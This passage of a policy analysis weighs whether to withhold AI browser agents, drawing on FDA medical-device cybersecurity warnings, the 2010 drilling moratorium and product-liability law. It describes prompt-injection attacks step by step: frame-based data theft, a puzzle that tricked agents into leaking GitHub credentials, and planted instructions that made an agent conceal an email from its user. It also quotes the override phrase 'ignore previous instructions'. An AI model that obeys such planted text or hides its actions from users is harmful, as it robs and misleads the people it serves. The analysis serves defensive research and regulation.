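A later insulin pump with a weakness in its wireless connection also stayed in use. In 2022 the FDA warned about Medtronic's MiniMed 600 series, which an attacker could access only while the user was pairing the pump with another component. Medtronic sent users instructions for reducing the risk instead of asking them to give up their pumps.

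### Contec's patient monitors

On 30 January 2025 the FDA warned about the Contec CMS8000, a monitor that displays vital signs, and the Epsimed MN-120, the same monitor under another name. Hospitals and some patients at home use these monitors. An unauthorised person might control one remotely or make it malfunction. The software also contained a backdoor, a hidden way to gain access, and the monitor would send patient data to an outside address when connected to the internet. The FDA knew of no related injuries or attacks.

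No patch was available when the FDA issued its warning, and its advice depended on how people used the monitor. The FDA told anyone who relied on remote monitoring, in which a doctor or nurse reads the results from elsewhere, to unplug the device and stop using it. Others could keep using it at the bedside if they disconnected the network cable and turned off the wireless connection. If they could not turn off the wireless connection, the FDA told them to stop using the monitor too.

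The FDA advised removing the dangerous connection and keeping whatever was still useful without it. Shutting down an AI browser's agent but leaving the ordinary browser running would be similar.

### Why the outcomes differed

The FDA has not published a formula that explains all four decisions, but the cases follow a fairly consistent pattern.

| Device | Who could attack it | Was there a patch? | What could users do without it? | FDA's advice |
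|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiq pump | Someone on the network, with medium skill | An interim update | Switch to another pump | Stop using it as soon as possible |
| Abbott pacemaker | Someone nearby, with high skill | Yes | Very little without surgery | Keep it and consider the update |
| MiniMed insulin pump | Someone nearby | No, and none was possible | Switch to another pump | Replace it |
| Contec monitor | Someone on the network | No | Use it offline, or find another monitor | Take it offline or stop using it |

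An attack on any of the four devices could have put a patient's life at risk, so the severity of the possible harm does not explain the differences. A risk that severe is a reason to act, but it does not determine which action is best.

The likelihood of an attack explains part of the pattern. The FDA was stricter about the two devices that someone could attack over a network than about the pacemakers, which only a skilled attacker nearby could hack. But an attacker also had to be near the insulin pumps, and the FDA advised patients to replace those.

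The clearest difference between the pacemakers and the insulin pumps is that Abbott had a patch and Medtronic could not make one for the pumps. The harm of going without the device also mattered. The FDA let patients keep Medtronic's heart implants before a patch existed, which suggests that the lack of a patch does not by itself justify removing a device when removal is dangerous.

So the FDA tends to take a hackable device out of use when an attack is plausible and could be serious, no adequate patch is available, and users can manage without the device. This rule fits the four cases, but they and a few comparisons can't prove that the agency will always follow it. The FDA's two decisions to tell users to switch pumps were also relatively easy, since one pump was already being phased out and the other had only a few thousand American users.

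As with browser agents, the absence of known victims proves little, because hospital staff could mistake an attack on a pump for an ordinary malfunction. The FDA acted on demonstrations alone, so its record is a better precedent than the car and hoverboard recalls for withholding an AI product before anyone is hurt.

An AI browser meets some of these conditions. Prompt injection works remotely, no patch removes it, and people can go back to an ordinary browser in minutes without endangering their health. The severity is less clear. A stolen email is usually much less serious than a wrong dose of insulin, but an agent with access to a bank account could do more damage.

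### How Europe compares

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Like section 524B, it makes security a requirement for selling a device. Makers must take information security into account when they develop software, and must specify the protection a device needs against unauthorised access.

The US and Europe differ mainly in who checks the product. The FDA reviews applications itself. In Europe, organisations called notified bodies certify most devices that pose more than a low risk, and national authorities supervise these bodies. After a device goes on sale, national authorities can order the maker to correct, withdraw or recall it.

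Under Article 98 of the regulation, European countries can also restrict a category or group of devices, prohibit it or take it off the market if they find a potential risk in it. The European Commission then assesses whether the measure is justified. On paper, "potential risk" is an easier standard to meet than the "unreasonable and substantial risk" required for an American ban.

The Abbott case shows how differences between regulators can affect patients. American pacemakers made from 28 August 2017 came with the new software installed. In Europe, where older rules then applied, Abbott had to wait for local approval. In the meantime, Abbott's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2017) told doctors it was appropriate to keep implanting pacemakers with the old software.

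### The limits of the model

Device regulation can be slow. An independent company reported the flaws in Abbott's heart devices in 2016, but the FDA did not approve the pacemaker update until August 2017, and defibrillator patients waited until April 2018. Hospira's fix for the LifeCare pump was also still waiting for FDA approval after the pump's flaws became public. Some of this time goes into development and testing, and the FDA says it usually doesn't need to approve routine security patches.

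Under Section 524B, the FDA examines the maker's plan for patching before the device goes on sale, so the agency does not have to examine every patch afterwards. A regulator of AI browsers could likewise approve a company's plan for testing and updating its agent, but it would still have to decide which updates, such as a change of model, needed a new review.

The process is also expensive. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA's standard fee was about $24,000 for a 510(k) application and about $540,000 for premarket approval, the stricter procedure for the riskiest devices. Small businesses pay less, but every applicant also has to pay for its own tests and documents. Large AI companies could easily afford this, but a volunteer project like OpenClaw in its early months might not be able to. A rule that only large companies could meet would reduce competition without necessarily making the remaining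 products safer.

The defined medical purpose is the hardest part of these rules to copy for AI products. A maker tells the FDA what its device is for, and the agency can then ask whether an attack would stop the device from doing that job safely. An insulin pump that delivers ten times the prescribed dose has plainly failed. A browser agent that forwards an email may be doing what its user wants or helping a thief, and the action looks the same in both cases. A regulator would have to specify what an agent must never do without the user's approval, such as sending private data to a new address, before a laboratory could test whether an attacker can make the agent do it.

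## When does a flaw belong to the whole category?

A flaw belongs to a whole category when every product in it can fail for the same reason, not just when the products share a name or market. Language models from every major developer can mistake text on a web page for an instruction, but only some AI browsers give their agents the combination of powers that allows this mistake to lead to theft. The case for withholding is therefore strongest for agents with that combination, whether or not their makers call them browsers.

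One way to check whether a flaw is shared is to explain the attack without naming the maker. In January 2026, a malicious link could take over OpenClaw because of a mistake in its own code, and that explanation fits no other agent. But the theft in the inbox story could happen with any agent that reads strangers' text and can open and send email, even one nobody has attacked yet.

### What the same-origin policy protects

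A web page's origin is the combination of its protocol, domain name and port. The same-origin policy stops a page from reading the contents of a page with a different origin, even when one appears inside the other in a frame, as many adverts do. For example, a hostile site that displays a bank's page in a frame cannot read the customer's balance, though the customer may see it.

An AI agent may be able to read both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how an attacker could exploit this.

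1. The user opens the attacker's page, which contains a frame showing a page from a sensitive site.
2. The user asks the agent for a summary.
3. The agent reads the page and the frame, along with a hidden instruction to copy the summary into a form on the attacker's page.
4. The agent fills in the form, which automatically sends its contents to the attacker.

Many sensitive sites don't allow other sites to frame them, which blocks this version of the attack. The reverse is more worrying, because a malicious advert in a frame could steal data from the legitimate page around it. If a browser allows either theft, its same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

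### Seven products tested

Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test websites and tried seven products by hand. The table gives the results most relevant to the theft. Atlas appears twice because it behaved differently with Agent Mode on.

| Product | Did the agent read frames from other sites? | Did it type into pages when the user asked? | Did it follow instructions on the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
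| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode off | No | Only with permission to switch modes | Only with permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

In Agent Mode, the theft on Atlas worked in both directions. Gemini, Claude and Comet refused to follow the page's instructions. The researchers attribute this to the models' training. They warn that a more sophisticated instruction might succeed, but they did not try to write one.

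Claude for Chrome had the widest powers. Like Atlas in Agent Mode, it could read a password that the screen showed only as dots. It was also the only product that could run its own code inside a web page, because it is an extension with permission to access every site.

Firefox had the clearest protection. When the user clicked a button to summarise a page, the browser sent the agent the main page's text and nothing about any frames, so even a cleverer instruction could not have made the agent reveal a frame's contents. But the agent also could not fill in a form or book a table.

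The evidence for Brave and Edge is less certain because the researchers could not always tell whether an agent was unable to do something or declined to do it. Edge's Copilot also read open tabs from different sites without asking permission, although it apparently could not act on a page.

The researchers gave all the makers more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the researchers wrote their paper.

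OpenAI's objection has some merit. To test whether agents would obey a page, the researchers told them to follow its instructions, and a real victim would have no reason to say that. But the objection is only about how hard it is to trick the agent. In making it, OpenAI does not dispute that Atlas gave the agent enough power to carry out the theft.

Microsoft helped fund the study with a gift, and its browser was among those that did well. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner published their prompts and test pages, so others can check the results.

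Their paper recommends avoiding AI browsers for now, which is stronger than their website's advice to proceed with caution. The recommendation also goes further than their results, since three of the products did not let the agent carry out the theft. One reason for the extra caution is that products change quickly. An update in late January, around the time of the tests, let Gemini type into pages.

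### Do all the models have the weakness?

The Washington study assumed that attackers would sometimes find a working prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues tested that assumption with a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, code, web pages and other material that an agent would read.

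To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and then hide it from the user. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted instruction told the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Attackers beat all 13 models. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

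The success of the same attacks on different models is better evidence of a shared cause than the fact that every model failed. The researchers took 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. One group of nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Separate mistakes by nine development teams are unlikely to explain this. The researchers suspect a weakness in something the models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions.

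Participants could reuse attacks that had worked on one model against another, so the attacks may look more transferable than they are. The success rates are also a poor guide to everyday danger, because attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real criminal often would not have. Only eight scenarios had the agent operate a computer screen, as many browser agents do, and developers have since reduced attack success rates in newer models.

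Even so, the weakest model failed 17 times as often as the strongest. The models share a weakness, but developers have much control over how often attackers can exploit it. A low rate can still matter for a popular product. If criminals made 10,000 attempts like those in the competition, a 0.5% rate would give them about 50 successes.

### LayerX's six out of six

In June 2026 the security company LayerX reported that it had made all six AI browsers and extensions it tested leak a user's login details. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the method. A malicious web page gave the agent a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as two plus two equals five. Once the agent solved it, the page told it to open a link and copy the contents of a text box. The link led to the victim's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent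 copied the login details it found there and sent them to the attacker.

LayerX used a harmless file for the test. According to SecurityWeek, it attributed the test's success to a weakness common to AI browsers, in which an agent that treats a situation as a game applies the game's rules to real actions.

The six products were Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, which come from smaller companies. Comet and the Claude extension had refused the Washington researchers' simple instruction, but LayerX's puzzle worked on both. This supports the researchers' warning that a refusal in one test is weak protection.

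LayerX benefits from alarming results because it sells companies a product to protect them from AI browsers, as CIO Influence reported. It also chose which products to test, and left out Brave, Edge and Firefox, whose agents probably could not have sent the data anywhere. Six successes against agents with the dangerous powers are little evidence about agents without them. The tests also don't give an attack success rate, since a single success is enough to show that a product can fail.

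LayerX told the makers about the attack between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX says the fix failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies never replied.

A regulator could reasonably treat OpenAI better than a company that ignored the report, but would still have to consider what the next puzzle might do.

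### Name, model or powers?

LayerX broke every AI browser it tested, while the Washington researchers found that some products had much stronger protection. Both results make sense when the browsers are grouped by what their agents can do instead of treated as a single category.

| Basis for the category | What it would wrongly include | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The name "AI browser" | Browsers whose agents cannot act on pages | Email assistants and coding tools with the same flaw |
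| The model | Limited products that use the same model | Powerful agents that use other models |
| The agent's powers | Powerful agents with unusually good defences | Harmful uses of powers that the definition leaves out |

Grouping products by model works badly. In the Washington study, Firefox's AI Mode and Claude for Chrome both used Claude, but Firefox gave it almost no powers, while the extension gave it wider powers than any other product did. Atlas also became much riskier when the user switched on Agent Mode. Withholding every product built on Claude would have removed one of the safest AI browsers and left Atlas and Comet available.

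Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a way to group agents by their powers. He warns that an attacker can easily steal a user's data if an agent combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

The agent in the inbox story had all three. The user's email was the private data, the web page was the attacker's content, and the agent could send a message. Removing any one of them would have stopped the theft.

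Many products outside the browser market have the same combination. Willison lists successful attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack, GitHub's tools for agents and many others. He also describes a later attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A user who wants to connect two pieces of software might send the agent to an online guide with an instruction hidden in tiny type. The agent could then gather passwords and code from the user's files and send them to a malicious site. A rule about browsers might not cover Antigravity, even though it has the same flaw.

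Most of the companies on Willison's list fixed the reported problem quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Removing that one capability took the product out of the dangerous category, and most of the product still worked. The companies did not have to teach the model to recognise every malicious instruction.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* proposes a more flexible limit. An agent that has read one site could contact only that site, and an agent that has read two or more could not contact any. This would have prevented the inbox theft, because the agent had read both the attacker's page and the user's email. It would not have prevented another of the firm's attacks, in which a malicious Instagram message contained instructions for the agent to collect the user's contacts. Instagram was the only site involved, so the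 agent could still have sent the names to the attacker in an Instagram message.

Willison's three powers also cover only data theft. The agent that hid the contract deadline in the attack competition did not need to send anything out. A category based on powers should therefore include agents that can both read strangers' text and delete, buy or change things without the user's approval.

### The drilling moratorium

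If a government withholds a whole category, makers of safer products may sue, and a judge may demand evidence that the products share the flaw. This happened after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous spill. On 28 May the US Department of the Interior suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. The order stopped work on 33 wells, and companies that supplied ships and services to the drillers sued.

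Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, ruling in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (Feldman, 2010) that the companies would probably be able to prove the order arbitrary. The government's safety report was about Deepwater Horizon and did not analyse the danger from the other rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. There was also no sign that officials had considered a narrower measure, such as suspending each rig until it met new safety rules.

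Officials had not justified the category's boundary either. Their report discussed the special risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the order covered anything deeper than 500 feet. The report's summary also implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, but eight of the experts involved publicly disagreed with the moratorium.

Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" But David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, said that if a Boeing 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground all 747s until it knew why (Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*).

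The two comparisons are compatible. Aircraft of one model share a design, so regulators could ground every 737 MAX without stopping all air travel. The government had to show that deepwater rigs were more like a single model than like aircraft in general. It had some evidence, including a study in which emergency equipment for cutting through drill pipe failed on three of the six rigs tested. Feldman could not see how this evidence supported a limit of 500 feet.

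### What happened after the ruling

On 12 July the department withdrew the first moratorium and issued a second with the same "scope and substance", according to the later appeal ruling, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013). The department supported the new order with more evidence and a fuller explanation.

The second order also defined the category differently. It applied to wells with certain kinds of blowout preventer, the equipment that seals a well in an emergency, according to an inter-agency government report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium on the Gulf Coast Economy* (2010). The type of blowout preventer was much closer to the suspected cause of the disaster than water depth, which was only a rough guide to danger.

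The department also argued that the spill had tied up the available clean-up equipment, so nobody could have responded properly to another spill. This argument did not depend on a shared flaw, so it applied even to a well-run rig. The department said it could end the suspension early if it resolved its concerns about safety, blowout containment and spill response. It lifted the order on 12 October, seven weeks ahead of schedule.

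No higher court decided whether Feldman was right about the first order, because the appeals court considered the question moot once the second order replaced it. Feldman held the government in contempt and later approved an award of about $530,000 in fees and costs. The appeals court reversed the contempt finding in 2013 because his injunction had applied only to the first order.

Hornbeck is therefore a limited obstacle to withholding a category. A government that wanted to withhold AI browsers could answer Feldman's objections by naming the powers that make them dangerous, testing products from several makers and explaining why a narrower measure would not work.

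Estimates of the moratorium's economic damage vary widely. The inter-agency report projected a temporary loss of up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs and $1.8 billion less spending by drilling companies. An economist at Louisiana State University estimated more than 19,500 lost jobs and $5 billion in lost economic activity, figures the oil industry publicised in the American Petroleum Institute's *New Study* (2010). Perez cites a 2018 law journal article that put the loss at roughly 60,000 jobs, and notes that rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

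Aldy found in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* that employment and wages rose in the parts of Louisiana most dependent on oil. His estimate combines the effects of the moratorium and the spill, which brought a huge clean-up operation to the region, so it does not show that the moratorium was harmless. It does suggest that the highest forecasts were wrong about the region as a whole, though individual businesses could have suffered badly.

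The disruption continued after the moratorium ended. Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana granted another injunction in *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar*, this time over delays in issuing drilling permits.

### Can a whole type of product be defective?

American courts have faced a similar question in lawsuits that blame an injury on a product's design. The injured person usually has to show that the maker could have used a safer design. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted this rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under the rule, whisky is not defective merely because alcohol is dangerous, since whisky without alcohol would be a different product.

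Some courts have gone further. In O'Brien v. Muskin (1983), a man dived into a shallow above-ground swimming pool and hit his head on the vinyl bottom. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the pool defective if its risks outweighed its usefulness, even if no safer lining existed. Two years later, Maryland's highest court made manufacturers of cheap, easily hidden handguns liable to people shot by criminals. The court described these guns by typical features, including a short barrel and a low price, but did not define them precisely.

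Legislators in both states restricted these rulings within a few years. New Jersey kept an exception for extremely dangerous products with little or no use. The law professors James Henderson and Aaron Twerski argued in 1991 that courts should not decide which types of product may exist. A trial concerns one person's injury, but removing a type of product affects all its users and the products they would use instead. The counterargument is that without liability for a whole type of product, a maker has less reason to worry about a danger that all its competitors' products share.

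Whether a flaw belongs to the whole category can depend on how a court defines the product. The Restatement gives the example of a toy gun that fires hard pellets. A toy gun that fires water is a safer alternative if the court defines the product as a toy gun, but there may be no safer alternative if the court defines it as a realistic toy gun that fires hard pellets.

AI browsers raise the same difficulty. Firefox's design is a safer alternative if the product is a browser with an AI assistant, but not if the product is an agent that can act on any website while logged in to the user's accounts. Someone who wants to withhold those agents can't point to a better version and has to argue that the whole type is too dangerous.

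### Too broad and too narrow

Withholding too broad a category takes safe products away from people and penalises the companies that designed them carefully. It also weakens the incentive to be careful. If a government had withheld all seven products in the Washington study, Mozilla would have gained nothing by limiting what its agent could read.

A category that is too narrow leaves equally dangerous products on sale. Suppose a regulator had withheld only Atlas because it was the one product on which the Washington researchers completed the theft. Its users could have switched to Comet, which LayerX's attack also defeated. The regulator would have penalized OpenAI because the researchers' attack on its product succeeded, without making OpenAI's customers any safer.

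A regulator can reduce the first error by letting makers apply for an exemption. It could withhold every agent with the dangerous combination of powers, then release any whose maker shows that it lacks one of them. This resembles the rig-by-rig approach that Feldman thought the government should have considered. The second error is harder to correct, because a company whose product falls outside the definition has no reason to point that out.

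Some companies will change a product just enough to escape a restriction. In January 2020 the US government announced a crackdown on flavoured e-cigarettes with replaceable cartridges. The policy left out disposable ones, and many teenagers switched to disposable brands such as Puff Bar. Puff Bar then began advertising synthetic nicotine, which fell outside a law written for nicotine from tobacco. Congress extended the law to synthetic nicotine in 2022.

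AI products are even easier to relabel. A rule about browsers might miss Claude for Chrome, which is an extension, or an agent moved by its maker from a browser to a chat app. A definition based on what a product can do would cover both. A maker could escape it by removing one of the listed abilities, but that would also remove the danger the rule was meant to address.

A maker might still try to split the powers between two agents. One would read web pages and save notes, and the other would read the notes and send emails. Neither would have the full combination of powers, but an instruction hidden in a web page could reach the second agent through the notes. The definition would have to treat agents that share text as one product. It would also have to cover an agent's memory, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, Gemini and Comet could carry information from one site to another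 through saved chats.

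## How should the risk of leaving a product available be weighed against the cost of removing it?

A product with a security flaw should stay available if its benefits outweigh the losses the flaw is likely to cause, including losses to people who never used it. Withholding the product also does harm, because people lose something useful and some switch to something more dangerous. A narrower measure is often better than either withholding the product or leaving it unrestricted, if it removes most of the risk and keeps most of the benefit. For AI browsers, the evidence currently supports narrower measures, since researchers have demonstrated many attacks but documented few real losses.

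### The calculation

The comparison takes six steps, using estimates for an average user over one year.

1. Estimate the benefit, such as the value of the time the product saves.
2. Estimate the chance that an attacker compromises the user, and multiply it by the loss when that happens. The result is the expected loss.
3. Add the harm to other people, such as friends whose messages were in a stolen inbox.
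4. Repeat these steps for each narrower measure.
5. Estimate what people would use if the product were gone, and how safe that would be.
6. Adjust for how long the fix will take.

Leaving the product on sale is worth B − p(L + H), where B is the benefit, p the chance of compromise, L the user's loss and H the harm to others. A measure narrower than withholding that cuts the benefit by a share c and the chance of compromise by a share r is worth (1 − c)B − (1 − r)p(L + H). Withholding is worth s × A, where s is the share of users who switch to an alternative and A is what the alternative is worth to each of them. A is negative if the alternative does more harm than good.

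In an invented example, an AI browser saves its average user $60 worth of time a year. Attackers compromise 5% of users each year, and each victim loses $3,000. The example assumes for now that no one else is harmed. The expected loss is $150, so leaving the browser on sale is worth −$90 per user a year. Withholding it is worth $0 if everyone goes back to an ordinary browser.

Suppose the maker instead blocked the agent from logged-in accounts while it was reading strangers' pages, and this cut compromises by 90% and the benefit by 40%. The user would keep $36 of benefit and face an expected loss of $15.

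| Option | Working | Value per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it on sale | $60 − $150 | −$90 |
| Narrower measure | $36 − $15 | +$21 |
| Withhold it, nobody switches | No benefit, no loss | $0 |
| Withhold it, 40% switch to something worse | 40% of −$200 | −$80 |

The narrower measure is the best option, though withholding is still better than doing nothing. Going from the narrower measure to withholding would remove the last $15 of expected loss but cost the user $36 of benefit.

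To be better than withholding the product, the narrower measure has to work nearly as well as its maker hopes. If nobody switches, it has to stop more than 76% of compromises. If attackers adapted and it stopped only 60%, it would be worth −$24.

The last row of the table assumes that 40% of users install an unprotected agent, worth −$200 a year to each of them, instead of going back to an ordinary browser. Withholding then averages −$80 across all the original users, only $10 better than doing nothing. A narrower measure can also drive people away. If one user in ten left for the unprotected agent, the average value of the narrower measure would fall from +$21 to about −$1.

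Harm to other people should be considered separately, because a user who understands the risk might accept it for the benefit, but the friends whose messages are in the inbox have not agreed to it. If each compromise also cost other people $1,000, leaving the browser on sale would be worth −$140 and the narrower measure would be worth +$16.

The time needed for a fix matters because withholding has one-off costs, such as moving work to another browser and back. If these costs were $10 per user and nobody switched to anything worse, withholding would be better than doing nothing only if the fix took longer than about six weeks. But attacks may surge once a flaw is public, as they can when working exploit code circulates. If the chance of compromise rose tenfold during the wait, withholding would recover its one-off costs in less than three days.

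### Compared with what?

The 5% in the example should be the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the AI browser adds. People with ordinary browsers also lose money to fake login pages. If 1% of them lose $3,000 this way in a year, the AI browser adds only four percentage points of risk, and leaving it on sale is worth −$60 instead of −$90.

When the user is the attacker, the risk added by leaving a product available depends on what other tools the attacker could use. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5, saying that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The research non-profit FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but that the safeguards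 of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Withholding one of the better-protected models would do little to stop an attacker who could get the same help from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it could still matter if the withheld model were much more capable.

Makers can also use marginal risk as an excuse not to fix the flaw. If every maker compares its product with an equally insecure rival, each can say that its own adds no risk, and nobody fixes the flaw. Withholding the whole category removes that excuse and many of the alternatives, so fewer users can switch to something just as dangerous. People could still run agents on their own computers, and a regulator would have to estimate how many users would do so.

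The answer therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls the choice an open question that might benefit from a common industry-wide approach.

### Harm that nobody can undo

An average does not distinguish losses that can be reversed, such as a stolen payment that a bank may refund, from permanent ones, such as the loss of privacy when a medical record is stolen.

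In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why permanent effects deserve extra weight. They considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. A developer who waits can still build later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. Waiting therefore has a value of its own if better information will arrive, even for someone who does not mind taking risks. Economists now call this quasi-option value.

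The same reasoning applies to an open-weight model, which its developer cannot take back. In a second invented example, a company has built a browser agent with a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and outside testers will know within a year whether the flaw exists. The example covers two years, during which a sound agent is worth $60 per user per year and a flawed one is worth −$90.

| Choice | Working | Value over two years |
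|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 70% of $120 − 30% of $180 | +$30 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if it is sound | 70% of $60 | +$42 |
| Offer it as a hosted service now, and withdraw it if it is flawed | 70% of $120 − 30% of $90 | +$57 |

Waiting is better than publishing now, even though the average outcome of publishing now is positive, because waiting avoids two years of harm that the company could not stop. For a hosted service, launching now is better than waiting, because the company can limit the damage to one year. So a company can be less strict about launching a product that it can withdraw quickly, provided that it really would withdraw it.

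This argument holds only if the year of waiting produces new information. If nobody tests the agent during that year, the company will face the same choice at the end of it and will have lost a year of benefits. Withholding can also do permanent damage. A start-up with one product might not survive a year without sales, and its users would then lose the product even if it later proved safe.

An average can also hide harm that spreads. An attacker's hidden instruction might make an agent that reads and sends email forward the instruction to the user's contacts, whose agents would then read it too. If each compromise led to an average of 0.5 more, there would be two victims in total for each initial victim, including the first. At 0.9, the total would be ten. At one or more, the attack would keep growing until somebody stopped it or there was nobody left to reach.

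The harm also depends on whether victims are robbed gradually or all at once. A year of attacks that rob 5% of users does the same average damage as a 5% chance of one attack that robs everyone on the same day. But banks and support staff could help a few victims at a time, and could not cope with all of them at once. Users of a shared design face more risk of a mass attack, since one working attack may succeed against many of them.

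### How much has prompt injection cost people?

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting AI security incidents, finds extensive academic research on AI agent security but relatively few documented incidents in operation. It still recommends acting early, because attacks on agents could do a lot of damage. Other researchers have searched the open web for planted instructions, which shows how often people try prompt injection but not how much anyone has lost.

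In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count of instructions planted on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, about half of what the public archive Common Crawl collected that month, for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, they found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two other databases brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

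Few of the common instructions resembled the one in the inbox story. The most widespread was to return random numbers, and others were to write a story. Many seemed intended to protect a site's content from AI systems or to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. About 1,500 were attempts to manipulate somebody's reputation. Site operators had planted roughly 80% of the instructions in the archive.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

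Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections in 2026. SecurityWeek reported that Google found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents or influence search results, and some malicious attacks. Some pages contained instructions for the AI to delete all the files on the user's computer. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google thought this was unlikely to work.

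*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub and found that the most common use was project owners directing their own agents. Counting every hidden instruction as an attack would therefore exaggerate the number of attackers.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk from ordinary browsing. If an agent reads 5,000 pages a year, eight in a million pages contain a planted instruction, and the agent follows 1% of the planted instructions it reads, its user has about a 0.04% chance of a successful injection each year. Even if every success cost $3,000, the expected loss would be about $1.20 a year. In the first invented example, leaving the browser on sale is better than withholding it if the chance of compromise is below 2%, which is fifty times this estimate.

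The estimate could be too high, because most of the instructions did not try to steal anything. It could also be much too low. The searches did not cover private email, where an attacker can choose the victim, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that Google left out social media. A careful criminal could avoid the telltale phrases. Victims may not notice a theft. Attackers also have more reason to target AI browsers as more people use them.

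The known losses do not justify withholding AI browsers, so anyone who wants to withhold them has to rely on a forecast. They might expect attacks to grow quickly, or think that a single attack could spread to many users before anyone noticed. Either would be a legitimate reason, but supporters should say what they expect to happen and by when, so that others can check.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

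Security teams often rate ordinary vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AI companies had no shared equivalent for jailbreaks when the government imposed export controls on Fable 5. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had worked on with partners. The scale has four questions.

- Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
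- Breadth: on how many different attacks does the same technique work?
- Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if no mitigation is likely soon, but may not lower it.

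Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale therefore accounts for marginal risk. It supports Anthropic's position on Fable 5, since a technique that gave attackers nothing new would score zero however easily it worked.

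Anthropic promises to begin deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, but it does not tie any level of the jailbreak severity scale to taking a model offline. The scale also does not measure what users would lose if a model were taken offline, so it cannot determine on its own when to withhold one.

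The Frontier Model Forum made a later proposal in November 2026. It also resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

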